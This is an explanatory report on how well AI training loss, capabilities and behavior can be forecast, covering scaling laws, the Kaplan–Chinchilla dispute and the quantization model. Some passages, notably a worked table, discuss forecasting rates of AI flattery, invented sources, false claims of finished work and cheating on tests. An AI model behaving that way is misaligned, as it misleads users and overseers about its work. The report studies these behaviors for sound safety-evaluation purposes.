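# How Well Training Loss, Capabilities and Behavior of AI Models Can Be Predicted, and What This Says About Expert Intuition

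## What is being predicted, and what counts as a good prediction?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers then turn it into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so developers try to predict how capable it will be before they spend the money. Safety researchers and regulators want forecasts so they can learn about problems, such as a model lying to its users, before millions of people use it.

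Before a training run ends, forecasters can sometimes predict the model's loss, a measure of how well it predicts text, to within a fraction of a percent. They are worse at predicting which tasks the model will be able to do, and are usually thought to be even worse at predicting how it will treat people. If so, a researcher's excellent record of predicting loss may tell us little about how well they can predict whether a model will deceive its users.

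### One model, from pretraining to release

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is long out of date, but it is a convenient example because OpenAI published some of its forecasts for the model.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, software cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. The loss for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the pretraining loss is the average over many tokens. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 1/100 gives 4.6, so lower is better. The developer pays mostly for compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes.

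OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of this loss. OpenAI trained smaller models by the same method, each with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a scaling law (a formula that relates loss to compute) to their results. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, it used the formula to predict the model's final loss, without using any partial results from the run. The loss was measured on internal code that OpenAI had kept out of the training data. The forecast was very close, though OpenAI showed this in a graph and gave no error figure. According to marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description page for one of a family of open models from 2026, a forecast registered in advance came within 0.2% of the largest model's final loss and used 300 times less compute than that model's training run.

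People who use a model usually care less about its loss than about what it can do, such as write a working program. Benchmarks measure this with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. HumanEval, for example, consists of Python programming problems, and a model's score is the share of its attempts that pass. OpenAI registered HumanEval forecasts before GPT-4 finished training, extrapolating from models with at most 1/1,000 of its compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the one group whose results OpenAI plotted and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI also wrote that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict", giving the example of a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4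 abruptly reversed the trend.

Post-training then turned GPT-4 from a text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and further training shifts the model toward the answers they prefer. This made no difference on average to GPT-4's results on multiple-choice exams, but it improved results on measures of factuality and of keeping to the behavior OpenAI wanted. So post-training changed the model's behavior but left many of its capabilities roughly the same.

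In February 2023 Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine, and a month later it confirmed that the chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4. Microsoft's post on the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers that didn't fit the tone Microsoft had designed. People were also using it for social entertainment, which Microsoft had not fully envisioned. OpenAI's published forecasts covered loss and performance on programming problems, and neither helps much in predicting how a chatbot will behave in a long session.

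The two later stages concern capabilities and dispositions. A capability is what a model can do when someone prompts or trains it to do its best. A low score does not prove that a capability is missing. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes having a capability (competence) from showing it (performance). A disposition, often called a "propensity", is what a model tends to do when nothing forces the choice, such as flattering, deceiving or cheating.

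The difference has a mathematical form in the work of Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. For a capability they use a standard model from psychological testing:

P(success) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the task, *a* sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. For a disposition they multiply two such curves, so that (up to a scaling factor) success requires θ to lie between a lower limit *b*ₗ and an upper limit *b*ᵤ:

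P(success) ∝ σ(*a*(θ − *b*ₗ)) · σ(*a*(*b*ᵤ − θ))

Their example is a choice between a sure $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which pay $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless agent takes the 1% chance and an overcautious one takes the sure $10, so both earn less on average than an agent who takes the 50% chance.

It is usually a decent bet that the next model will score higher on a test of ability. Forecasters have no such default for dispositions, because no direction of change counts as improvement, and a shift that helps in one situation may hurt in another. The tools for measuring dispositions are also newer. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (October 2026) offers its rubrics and test items as support for future research.

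### The predictability gradient

The predictability gradient is the claim that forecasts are most accurate for loss, less accurate for capabilities, and least accurate for behavior. Researchers still repeat the claim that capabilities are harder to predict than loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, states that developers can predict aggregate loss before training, but sudden transitions make this kind of extrapolation fail for individual capabilities.

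A large model's loss on a broad range of text improves predictably with more compute, data and parameters, and its average performance across many tasks loosely follows. Yet *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential paper from the AI company Anthropic, argued that nobody can say ahead of time which specific capabilities a model will have, what inputs people will give it or what outputs it will produce. The paper compared this to weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a given day.

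For specific capabilities they collected three jumps from earlier work:

- GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion model managed 8%, and the 175-billion model 80%.
- DeepMind's Gopher models stayed under 30% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing earns 25%, up to about 6 billion parameters. The 280-billion model reached 60%.
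- A family of Google models went from solving 6% of programming problems to 13% when its size doubled, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase.

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" argues that a capability can go unnoticed until someone gives a model an input that calls for it. As an example, the researchers gave language models descriptions of criminal defendants and asked which would reoffend, a use they considered inappropriate. The largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool, and it reproduced much of that tool's racial bias. To illustrate that outputs are also hard to predict, the researchers asked an assistant to say something offensive, and it instead listed offenses by other AI systems and made up some of the details.

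The three jumps establish less than later retellings suggest. They are selected examples, and Ganguli and colleagues reported from their own experience that jumps occur in "only a minority of tasks", though not rarely. The paper also cites no prior forecast of three-digit addition, so the jumps don't show that a forecast failed. A steep graph drawn afterwards shows that a simple extrapolation of the score would have missed the jump, but a better method might have predicted it.

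The paper does not quite state the three-step gradient either. It groups capabilities and outputs together as unpredictable without ranking them, and one of its results fits the ranking poorly. The toxicity of the models' text, which is a behavior, rose smoothly with model size, while the ability to do three-digit addition did not.

### Four checks on a forecast

A 0.2% error in predicting a model's loss can't be compared directly with a surprise about how a chatbot behaves, because the two have no common unit. The comparison is fairer if we check four things about each forecast: whether it beats a naive baseline, how far it extrapolates, what it takes as given, and whether a formula or a person made it.

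Meteorologists have long compared forecasts with a naive forecast. *Forecast verification*, a reference site that weather researchers maintain, distinguishes association (how strongly forecasts and outcomes correlate), accuracy (how close they are) and skill (how much more accurate the forecasts are than a naive one). A common naive forecast is persistence, the assumption that nothing will change.

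These can differ widely. Suppose a company tracks how often each of five kinds of misbehavior occurs per 100,000 conversations and forecasts the rates for its next model.

| Misbehavior | Old model (the "no change" forecast) | Method's forecast | New model, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 400 | 340 | 420 |
| Invented sources | 200 | 250 | 190 |
| False claims of finished work | 100 | 70 | 110 |
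| Forbidden content | 40 | 60 | 36 |
| Cheating on tests | 10 | 5 | 12 |

The method's forecasts have a correlation of 0.95 with the outcomes, but they miss by 42 on average, while a forecast of "no change" misses by 9. One common skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the method's error to the "no change" error. The method scores about −3.6, and only a score above zero would indicate skill. It also got the direction of every change wrong.

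The correlation is high because flattery is about 35 times as common as cheating, and any forecast that gives common behaviors high rates and rare ones low rates will correlate with the outcome. Correlation also ignores a constant multiplier, so a forecast that doubled every true rate would score a perfect 1. The remedy is to correlate predicted changes with actual changes, which gives −0.99 in this example. Weather forecasters were already doing this in 1957. Petterssen explained that year in *A Note on Verification of Prognostic Charts* that high correlations between predicted and observed air pressure would often result from persistence alone.

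This problem has already arisen in AI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often OpenAI's models would misbehave after release. Across 60 combinations of misbehavior and release, forecasts and outcomes correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The paper also compared the method with a baseline that assumed each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the release with the strictest test, the method beat this baseline in 11 of 20 categories and showed no overall advantage on the measure chosen in advance (p = 0.66). It did better in the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the baseline in 8 of them.

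The choice of baseline can also make a method look better than it is. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicted how further training on harmless-looking data would change a model's rate of unsafe answers, and compared its predictions with a random baseline. In one test, the rate rose from 40.75% to 44.85%, while the method predicted 52.10%. The prediction had the right direction but was off by 7.25 percentage points, whereas predicting no change would have been off by 4.10.

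Loss forecasts do well by the same standard. An error of 0.2% reflects real skill, because loss falls by far more than that over a 300-fold increase in compute.

A forecast that reaches further deserves more credit for the same error. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss across a factor of 10,000 in compute and its HumanEval performance across a factor of 1,000. Krajewski et al. (2026), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted task accuracy for models with up to 6.7 times the training compute of those used to fit the prediction. For behavior, the distance is often how many more situations a system meets in use than in testing. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that a developer may test a system on thousands or millions of inputs before release, but the system may then meet billions. The worst failure in use is therefore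 likely to be one that no test contained. When the paper's forecasts were extrapolated from a small sample of toxic prompts to a larger one, the forecast of the worst response was too low for all eleven language models tested.

Forecasts differ in how much they take as given. A scaling law for loss assumes that the developer will use the same kind of data and the same training method and change only the scale. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) assumes a known dataset for further training and predicts, before that training happens, whether the model will become broadly misaligned. Williams and colleagues had the finished model and estimated its behavior by running it on real conversations from its predecessor's users. The forecasts that take the least as given are about models that do not exist yet, built by methods nobody has settled on. In one of these, included in the collection *2025 in AI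 predictions*, the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026.

Differences in how much forecasters know could explain a good part of why loss seems easier to predict than behavior. A loss forecast for a known training recipe and a guess about a future model's character differ in both the quantity predicted and the information available, so comparing them can't show which difference caused the larger error.

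Two people who fit the same formula to the same data get the same prediction, and the formula's past errors are a fair guide to its next one under similar conditions. A person's forecasts have no such record unless someone writes them down and scores them, and psychologists trust expert intuition only where experts have had reliable signs to learn from and feedback on their mistakes. Formulas also depend on human judgment, because people choose the formula and the data. OpenAI's HumanEval formula needed small models to solve the problems at least occasionally, so the researchers fitted it only to problems that every model had solved at least once. That was sensible, but it meant the formula did not cover the hardest problems, where a new ability would have been most surprising.

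## How accurately can pretraining loss be forecast?

The most widely used formula for forecasting pretraining loss became popular through the work of Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because many different words can reasonably follow the same text. A/N^a is the extra loss from using a model of limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Both terms shrink toward zero as N and D grow. Researchers find the five constants E, A, B, a and b by fitting the formula to models they have already trained.

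Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Their model Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28

= 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With a loss of 1.94, a model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 14% (e^−1.94), compared with about 18% at the floor. Loss falls slowly with scale. Doubling Chinchilla's parameters would multiply the 0.083 parameter term by 0.79, lowering the total loss by about 0.018, or just under 1%.

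### Fitting small runs and extrapolating

To make a forecast, a developer trains small models of various sizes on different amounts of text and fits the formula's constants to their final losses. The developer then puts the large model's planned N and D into the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues used more than 400 runs, with models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They chose a measure of error that limits the influence of unusual runs, because otherwise the smallest runs pulled the fit away from the large runs they wanted to predict.

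Forecasts can hold over large increases in compute because the part of the loss above the floor follows a power law, or nearly does. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts that part by about the same factor, so it forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Averaging the loss over a huge number of tokens also helps.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that some such lines extended over more than seven orders of magnitude. When data was plentiful, each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. Their formula implied that loss would keep falling toward zero, although they noted that the curve would have to flatten eventually.

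For its GPT-4 forecast, OpenAI used the simpler formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is compute and c is the floor. A run of GPT-4's size costs too much to adjust by trial and error, so OpenAI had tried to build training methods that behave the same way at every scale. The loss forecast tested whether it had succeeded. Predicting the loss therefore depended partly on engineering a predictable training run.

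### How large the errors are

Several papers from 2026 report forecast errors similar to the 0.2% for the open Delphi models. *InfoLaw* (2026) predicted the loss of language models with up to 7 billion parameters, including some trained on data mixtures not covered by the fit. Its average error was 0.15% and its largest was 0.96%. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to models of particle physics data, then predicted the loss of five models trained afterwards with up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The errors averaged 0.26% and none exceeded 0.66%.

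Other forecasts were less accurate. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and used it to predict the loss of models with 60 to 600 million. The typical error was about 8% on the larger models and about 5% on the runs used to fit the law. The problem was harder because the law also had to cover training that repeats the same text. In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026), the standard formula overestimated the loss of the largest models, which had about 1.07 billion parameters.

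Percentage errors make loss forecasts look somewhat more accurate than they are, because most of the loss is a floor that can't be removed. In the Chinchilla example, only 0.25 of the total loss of 1.94 could ever be removed. An error of 1% in the total is about 8% of that removable part, which is roughly the improvement a developer would get from doubling the model's size. An error of 0.2% is still very good, at under 2% of the removable part.

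A forecast that loss stays the same as compute grows would be far less accurate. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model with 1/300 of Chinchilla's compute and the same ratio of text to parameters would have a loss of about 2.27, which is 17% higher than Chinchilla's.

### The dispute over model size and data

Besides the loss of one planned model, a developer usually wants to know how to split a fixed compute budget between model size and training text to get the lowest loss. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so doubling the number of parameters (N) means halving the number of training tokens (D).

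In the two best-known papers on scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, and Hoffmann and colleagues estimated C^0.50. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's rule gives a model about 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann's rule increases both by about 3.2 times.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule against Kaplan's at a budget of 10^21 operations. Kaplan's rule gave an optimal size of about 4.7 billion parameters, and theirs gave about 2.9 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one reached a lower loss. They then trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task they measured. By then, developers had spent several years building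 models that were too large for the amount of training text.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, worked out what had gone wrong by rebuilding Kaplan's experiment and changing one thing at a time. Kaplan and colleagues had first measured an exponent of 0.88 and then adjusted it to 0.73 to allow for their choice of batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates. Porian and colleagues started from the unadjusted version. On one of their two datasets, the exponent fell as follows:

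| Change, added to those above it | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size (and drop the decay) | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understated compute by about 10% for the larger models but about 90% for the smallest. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warmup, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) rises gradually. The smallest models were still in warmup when they should have been finishing training. They needed extra text to get past it, which made small models appear to need more data than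 they do. The batch size caused a similar problem because it left small models with only a few hundred updates.

Hoffmann and colleagues had a better rule than Kaplan's, but they were mostly wrong about why the two differed. They blamed learning-rate decay, the gradual reduction of the learning rate later in training. Porian and colleagues found that decay explained little of the difference, and they matched Hoffmann's exponent without it.

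Pearce and Song (2024) give a simpler explanation in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. Kaplan and colleagues had not counted embedding parameters, which link tokens to the network's internal numbers. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to generate artificial loss curves for models of Kaplan's sizes, removed the embedding parameters from the count, and fitted a power law. They got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

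The two explanations overlap, although Pearce and Song did not identify the warmup problem. In both, the mistakes distort small models far more than large ones. This tilts the fitted line, which causes larger forecast errors the further the line extends.

Kaplan's setup nevertheless gave a reasonable curve for the loss itself. When Porian and colleagues plotted the best loss at each level of compute, the curve from their reproduction of Kaplan's setup nearly matched the one from the fully corrected setup. Poor tuning had made the small models' losses too high, leaving a layer out of the count had made their compute too low, and the two errors happened to cancel. A forecaster could therefore have predicted loss well from this setup and still given bad advice about model size.

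### An error in the standard formula

Hoffmann's published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original runs from a graph, reading each model's loss from the color of its dot, and refitted the formula. They found that Hoffmann's paper had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The original fitting software had also stopped before it reached the best fit, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed.

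Putting both sets of constants into the formula gives:

| | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Extra loss from Chinchilla's limited size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from its limited text | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Chinchilla's total loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Total with 100 times the parameters and 100 times the text | 1.75 | 1.85 |

The total predicted losses for Chinchilla differ by only 2%, even though the corrected data term is less than half the published one. The gap grows with compute, to about 5% for a model with 10,000 times Chinchilla's compute. The error matters much more for deciding how to use compute. At Chinchilla's scale, the published constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, which is what Chinchilla used and what Hoffmann's two other methods supported.

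The original paper reported much less uncertainty, putting the exponent for the best model size between 0.454 and 0.455 by this method. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500. The early stop also made the range too narrow, because the software barely moved from its starting point each time it repeated the fit.

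### How much tuning a scaling law needs

Many researchers concluded from such problems that scaling laws are unreliable for models below about 100 million parameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the laws exist even at 4 million parameters, but that most experiments tune the models too little to reveal them.

They trained models at seven sizes, from 4 to 268 million parameters. They fitted the law on the four smallest sizes (4 to 34 million), used the 67 and 134 million sizes to guide their decisions, and kept the 268 million size for the final test. At each size they drew random configurations of seven settings, including learning rate, batch size and warmup length. They tried more than 800 at each of the four smallest sizes and 64 at the largest.

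They then checked what they would have found with fewer configurations per size. With 4, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 there was still too much noise to estimate one. With 64, a law was clear but extrapolated poorly. They got an accurate law only with 256.

This is because the formula describes the best loss a model of each size can reach, while the loss a researcher gets from trying only a few settings depends partly on luck. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million (bits per character is a version of loss that can be compared across tokenizers). Four random tries therefore have about a 28% chance of producing at least one result that good for the smallest model and about a 73% chance for the larger one. As a result, small models look worse than they are, by an amount that varies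 from size to size, and this error carries over into the fitted curve.

Other choices made the scaling law more accurate, but a law held without them. Tuning separately for each amount of training text halved the squared error on the test models, and letting the learning rate decay cut it by 98%. Lourie and colleagues also tried six ways of counting parameters, and all of them gave reasonable laws. This need not conflict with Pearce and Song, who studied the recommended model size, while Lourie and colleagues were predicting loss. The Hoffmann correction shows that a forecast of total loss can stay accurate despite errors that badly distort the recommended model size.

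Models this small can be tuned thoroughly. A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one graphics processor, and training a model with 1 billion parameters once takes as much compute as 65,536 such runs.

Long extrapolations were unreliable even with good tuning. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times to separate samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, because the estimated floor varied widely from sample to sample. Small models have losses far above the floor, so their results are little help in estimating it. For a large enough model, the other two terms are close to zero, so the forecast is mostly an estimate of the floor.

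In one of their comparisons, the predicted winner depended on whether they assumed a shared floor. They asked whether a network works better with its normalization layers, which keep its internal numbers in a steady range, before or after each main processing step. When they gave each design its own floor, they predicted that the "after" design would eventually win, at sizes beyond any they had tested. When they assumed a shared floor, they predicted that the "before" design would stay ahead. The data could not show which assumption was right, so they made a sensible judgment and favored "before" because it was easier to tune and scaled better over the sizes they had measured.

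A more flexible formula does not necessarily improve the forecast. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that their curve bends at high compute, so fits to small and large models give different forecasts. More power-law terms could account for the bend, but Zhao and Ren (2026) explain in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* that these terms are almost impossible to tell apart over a narrow range of small models, so slight noise in the data can cause severe errors beyond that range. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) likewise finds that uncertainty grows with distance from the small runs, and that having to estimate the floor adds to it.

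### What a loss forecast takes as given

The assumption that only the scale will change means that even the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, has to stay the same. If a new tokenizer cuts text into longer pieces, each piece is harder to predict, and the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. Kaplan and colleagues warned that for this reason some of their constants have no fundamental meaning.

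The data also has to stay similar. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best way to split compute between parameters and training data was nearly the same for web pages and computer code, but every run they analyzed used less than one full pass of the data. Developers who run short of new text and repeat old text need a different formula. *InfoLaw* allows the data to vary more by accounting for its quality and how often it repeats, but it still needs small runs to measure how both affect loss.

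The training method matters in the same way. Porian and colleagues found that loss extrapolated well when they tuned the optimizer at each size, and poorly in their other experiments. With tuning, they predicted the best settings for a model of 901 million parameters, trained it once, and got a loss of 2.943, in line with the trend from smaller runs. If a developer changes the optimizer or the network's design between smaller and larger runs, the loss may follow a different curve, which can't be predicted from the earlier runs.

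These formulas cover only pretraining, not the reinforcement learning that follows, which rewards answers whether or not they match existing text.

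## Why is an average easier to forecast than its parts?

Pretraining loss is an average over millions of tokens, while a test of a single skill may have only a few hundred questions. Averaging makes loss easier to forecast because it reduces the random error in each measurement and blends many abrupt changes into one smooth curve. Only the blending explains why a model's loss can fall steadily while its ability to add three-digit numbers appears abruptly.

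### Sampling noise

Suppose a model's losses on individual tokens have a standard deviation of 3, a plausible figure when most tokens are easy and a few are very hard. The standard error of the mean is the typical error that comes from testing one sample of text and not another. For 10 million independent tokens it is

3/√10,000,000 ≈ 0.001

or 0.05% of a loss of 2. For a test of 200 questions on which the model is right half the time, it is

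√(0.5 × 0.5/200) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. Two such tests could easily give scores of 47% and 53% for the same model.

Tokens aren't independent, because a model that predicts one sentence of a chemistry paper poorly will probably predict the next one poorly too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a correction for tests whose questions come in related groups. If scores within a group are perfectly correlated, each group counts as a single observation.

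The same reasoning applies to tokens in a document. If the 10 million tokens come from 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and the losses of any two tokens in the same document have a correlation of 0.01, the standard error is multiplied by √(1 + 999 × 0.01) ≈ 3.3, to about 0.003. If the correlation were perfect, the standard error would be 0.03, or 1.5% of the loss. Much of this error cancels when a developer measures small and large models on the same text.

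Noise can't explain the jumps in capabilities, though. The standard error on a 200-question test is at most about 3.5 percentage points, far less than GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition. A test with a million addition problems would have shown the same jump more precisely.

### How sudden changes add up to a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain how loss could fall smoothly even if a model gains every skill suddenly. They suppose that predicting text draws on a long list of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta, such as knowing how to continue a numbered list. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and training picks up the most widely useful skills first. The *k*th skill on the list is useful for a fraction pₖ of predictions, and these fractions follow a power law:

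pₖ = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α sets how quickly the fractions shrink, and ζ(α+1) is a constant that makes them add up to 1. In the simplest version, each prediction depends on exactly one skill. The loss is *b* if the model lacks that skill and *a* if it has it. A model with the first *n* skills then has a mean loss of

Lₙ = a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

The sum in the second bracket is the share of predictions that depend on a missing skill. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

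Lₙ ≈ a + (b − a) n^−α / (α ζ(α+1))

So the loss above the floor *a* is proportional to n^−α, which is a power law. With α = 0.4, a = 1 and b = 5, the numbers are:

| Skills learned | Predictions that depend on a missing skill | Mean loss | Fall in mean loss from the next skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 2.26 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 13% | 1.51 | 0.0020 |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 1.20 | 0.00008 |
| 10,000 | 2.0% | 1.08 | 0.000003 |

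Each time the number of learned skills grows tenfold, the loss above the floor is divided by about 2.5. The 101st skill matters for about one prediction in 2,000. When the model learns it, the loss on those predictions drops from 5 to 1. The model would go from failing to passing a benchmark that tests only that skill, but its mean loss would fall by only 0.002.

Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so a model ten times as large has ten times as many skills. They also assume that a model must train on a certain number of examples of each skill to learn it. If that number is 1,000, the model learns the 100th skill after about 2 million training examples and the 1,000th after about 49 million. Loss then falls more slowly with data than with parameters, with an exponent of α/(α+1), or 0.29 here.

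The curve is smooth only because there are many skills and each later one lowers the loss only slightly. After *n* skills, the next one removes about α/n of the remaining loss above the floor, which is 0.4% after 100 skills. If each skill were half as common as the one before, every new skill would remove half of the remaining loss, and the curve would drop in steps no matter how many tokens the loss was averaged over.

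*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a visible bump in real loss curves when a model forms induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. Repetition is common enough in text that this one change shows up in the average. The paper notes that the emergence of arithmetic would be "microscopic" on the same curve.

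Michaud and colleagues tested their quantization model on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd or even number of ones. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, while the mean loss fell smoothly. Not all the exponents matched the model's predictions. The exponent for training steps was 0.45 rather than the predicted 0.29, because the networks learned rare subtasks faster than expected. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise finds that the quantization model usually underestimates this exponent.

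### Whether language models learn this way

The evidence from real language models is less clear. Michaud and colleagues measured the losses of Pythia, a family of open language models, on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it improved over several sizes. They suggest that most predictions draw on several skills, but acknowledge that learning may simply be gradual. They write that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces.

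They also sorted 10,000 of the smallest model's predictions into groups that seemed to use the same skill, to test whether the group sizes followed the predicted power law. They expected a slope of −1.08, based on a scaling exponent of 0.083, and found −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is weak support, because many other slopes would also have fit. The exponent of 0.083 is close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues got from a formula with no floor, but Hoffmann's exponent for model size, 0.34, would imply a slope of −1.34, which is also within the uncertainty.

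Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer stronger evidence in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They followed individual tokens through more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens. Typically, a token's loss stayed high, dropped over a short stretch of training and then leveled off. The drop came at about the same point in runs with different random seeds. Drops for different tokens had similar shapes and differed mainly in timing. The models learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later, roughly following a power law.

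Wang and colleagues then gave every token the same average drop and kept only the differences in timing. This closely reproduced how fast the total loss fell with more training steps, more data and larger models. Some of the agreement is automatic because the total loss is the average of the token losses, but timing alone might not have been enough. When they gave extra weight to training samples with many tokens due to be learned in a chosen stretch of training, validation loss fell 11% faster. These results support the idea that smooth loss curves consist of many staggered drops, but they don't establish why the timings follow a power law.

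### Other explanations of the power law

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) and *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) derive the power law without assuming that skills appear suddenly. An image may consist of thousands of numbers, but real images vary in far fewer independent ways, say *d*. A network with more parameters or more data can divide this *d*-dimensional space into smaller regions and fit each one separately. Halving the width of the regions requires 2^d times as many regions. If the network fits a straight line within each region, its error shrinks with the square of the width, and the loss shrinks with the square of the error. Halving the width therefore divides the loss by 16, which gives an exponent of 4/d. With d = 10, it takes 1,024 times as many parameters to divide the loss above the floor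 by 16.

This prediction held closely when Bahri and colleagues trained one network to imitate another and could choose *d*. They called the relationship "less clear" on standard image datasets. Adding noise to images changed the exponent, while merging 100 image categories into broader ones did not, which suggests that the exponent depends more on the structure of the inputs than on the task.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) proposes that more training text lets a model use longer contexts. Tokens far apart are only weakly related, so a model needs a lot of text to tell the relation from chance. If the strength of the relation falls with distance *n* as n^(−β), and chance correlations in *P* tokens of text are about P^(−1/2), the longest useful context grows as P^(1/(2β)). The uncertainty about the next token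 falls with context length as n^(−γ), so the loss above the floor falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

They measured β and γ and predicted exponents of 0.185 for a collection of short children's stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. Both were consistent with the loss curves of models they trained. This is an unusually specific success, but they needed trained models to estimate γ, and the useful contexts in their tests were at most a few tens of tokens long. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) also derives scaling laws from a property of language, the power law that word frequencies follow.

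A very different explanation puts the cause in the network. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) studies softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities or into weights on earlier words. The network can put nearly all the weight on one option only if the scores become large, but the training signal that increases them weakens as they grow. If loss is proportional to 1/s, where *s* is the size of the scores, then *s* grows at a rate proportional to 1/s², so *s* grows as t^(1/3) and loss falls as t^(−1/3), where *t* is training time. Liu and colleagues found exponents close to 1/3 in two families of open language models. Their theory covers training time but not model size.

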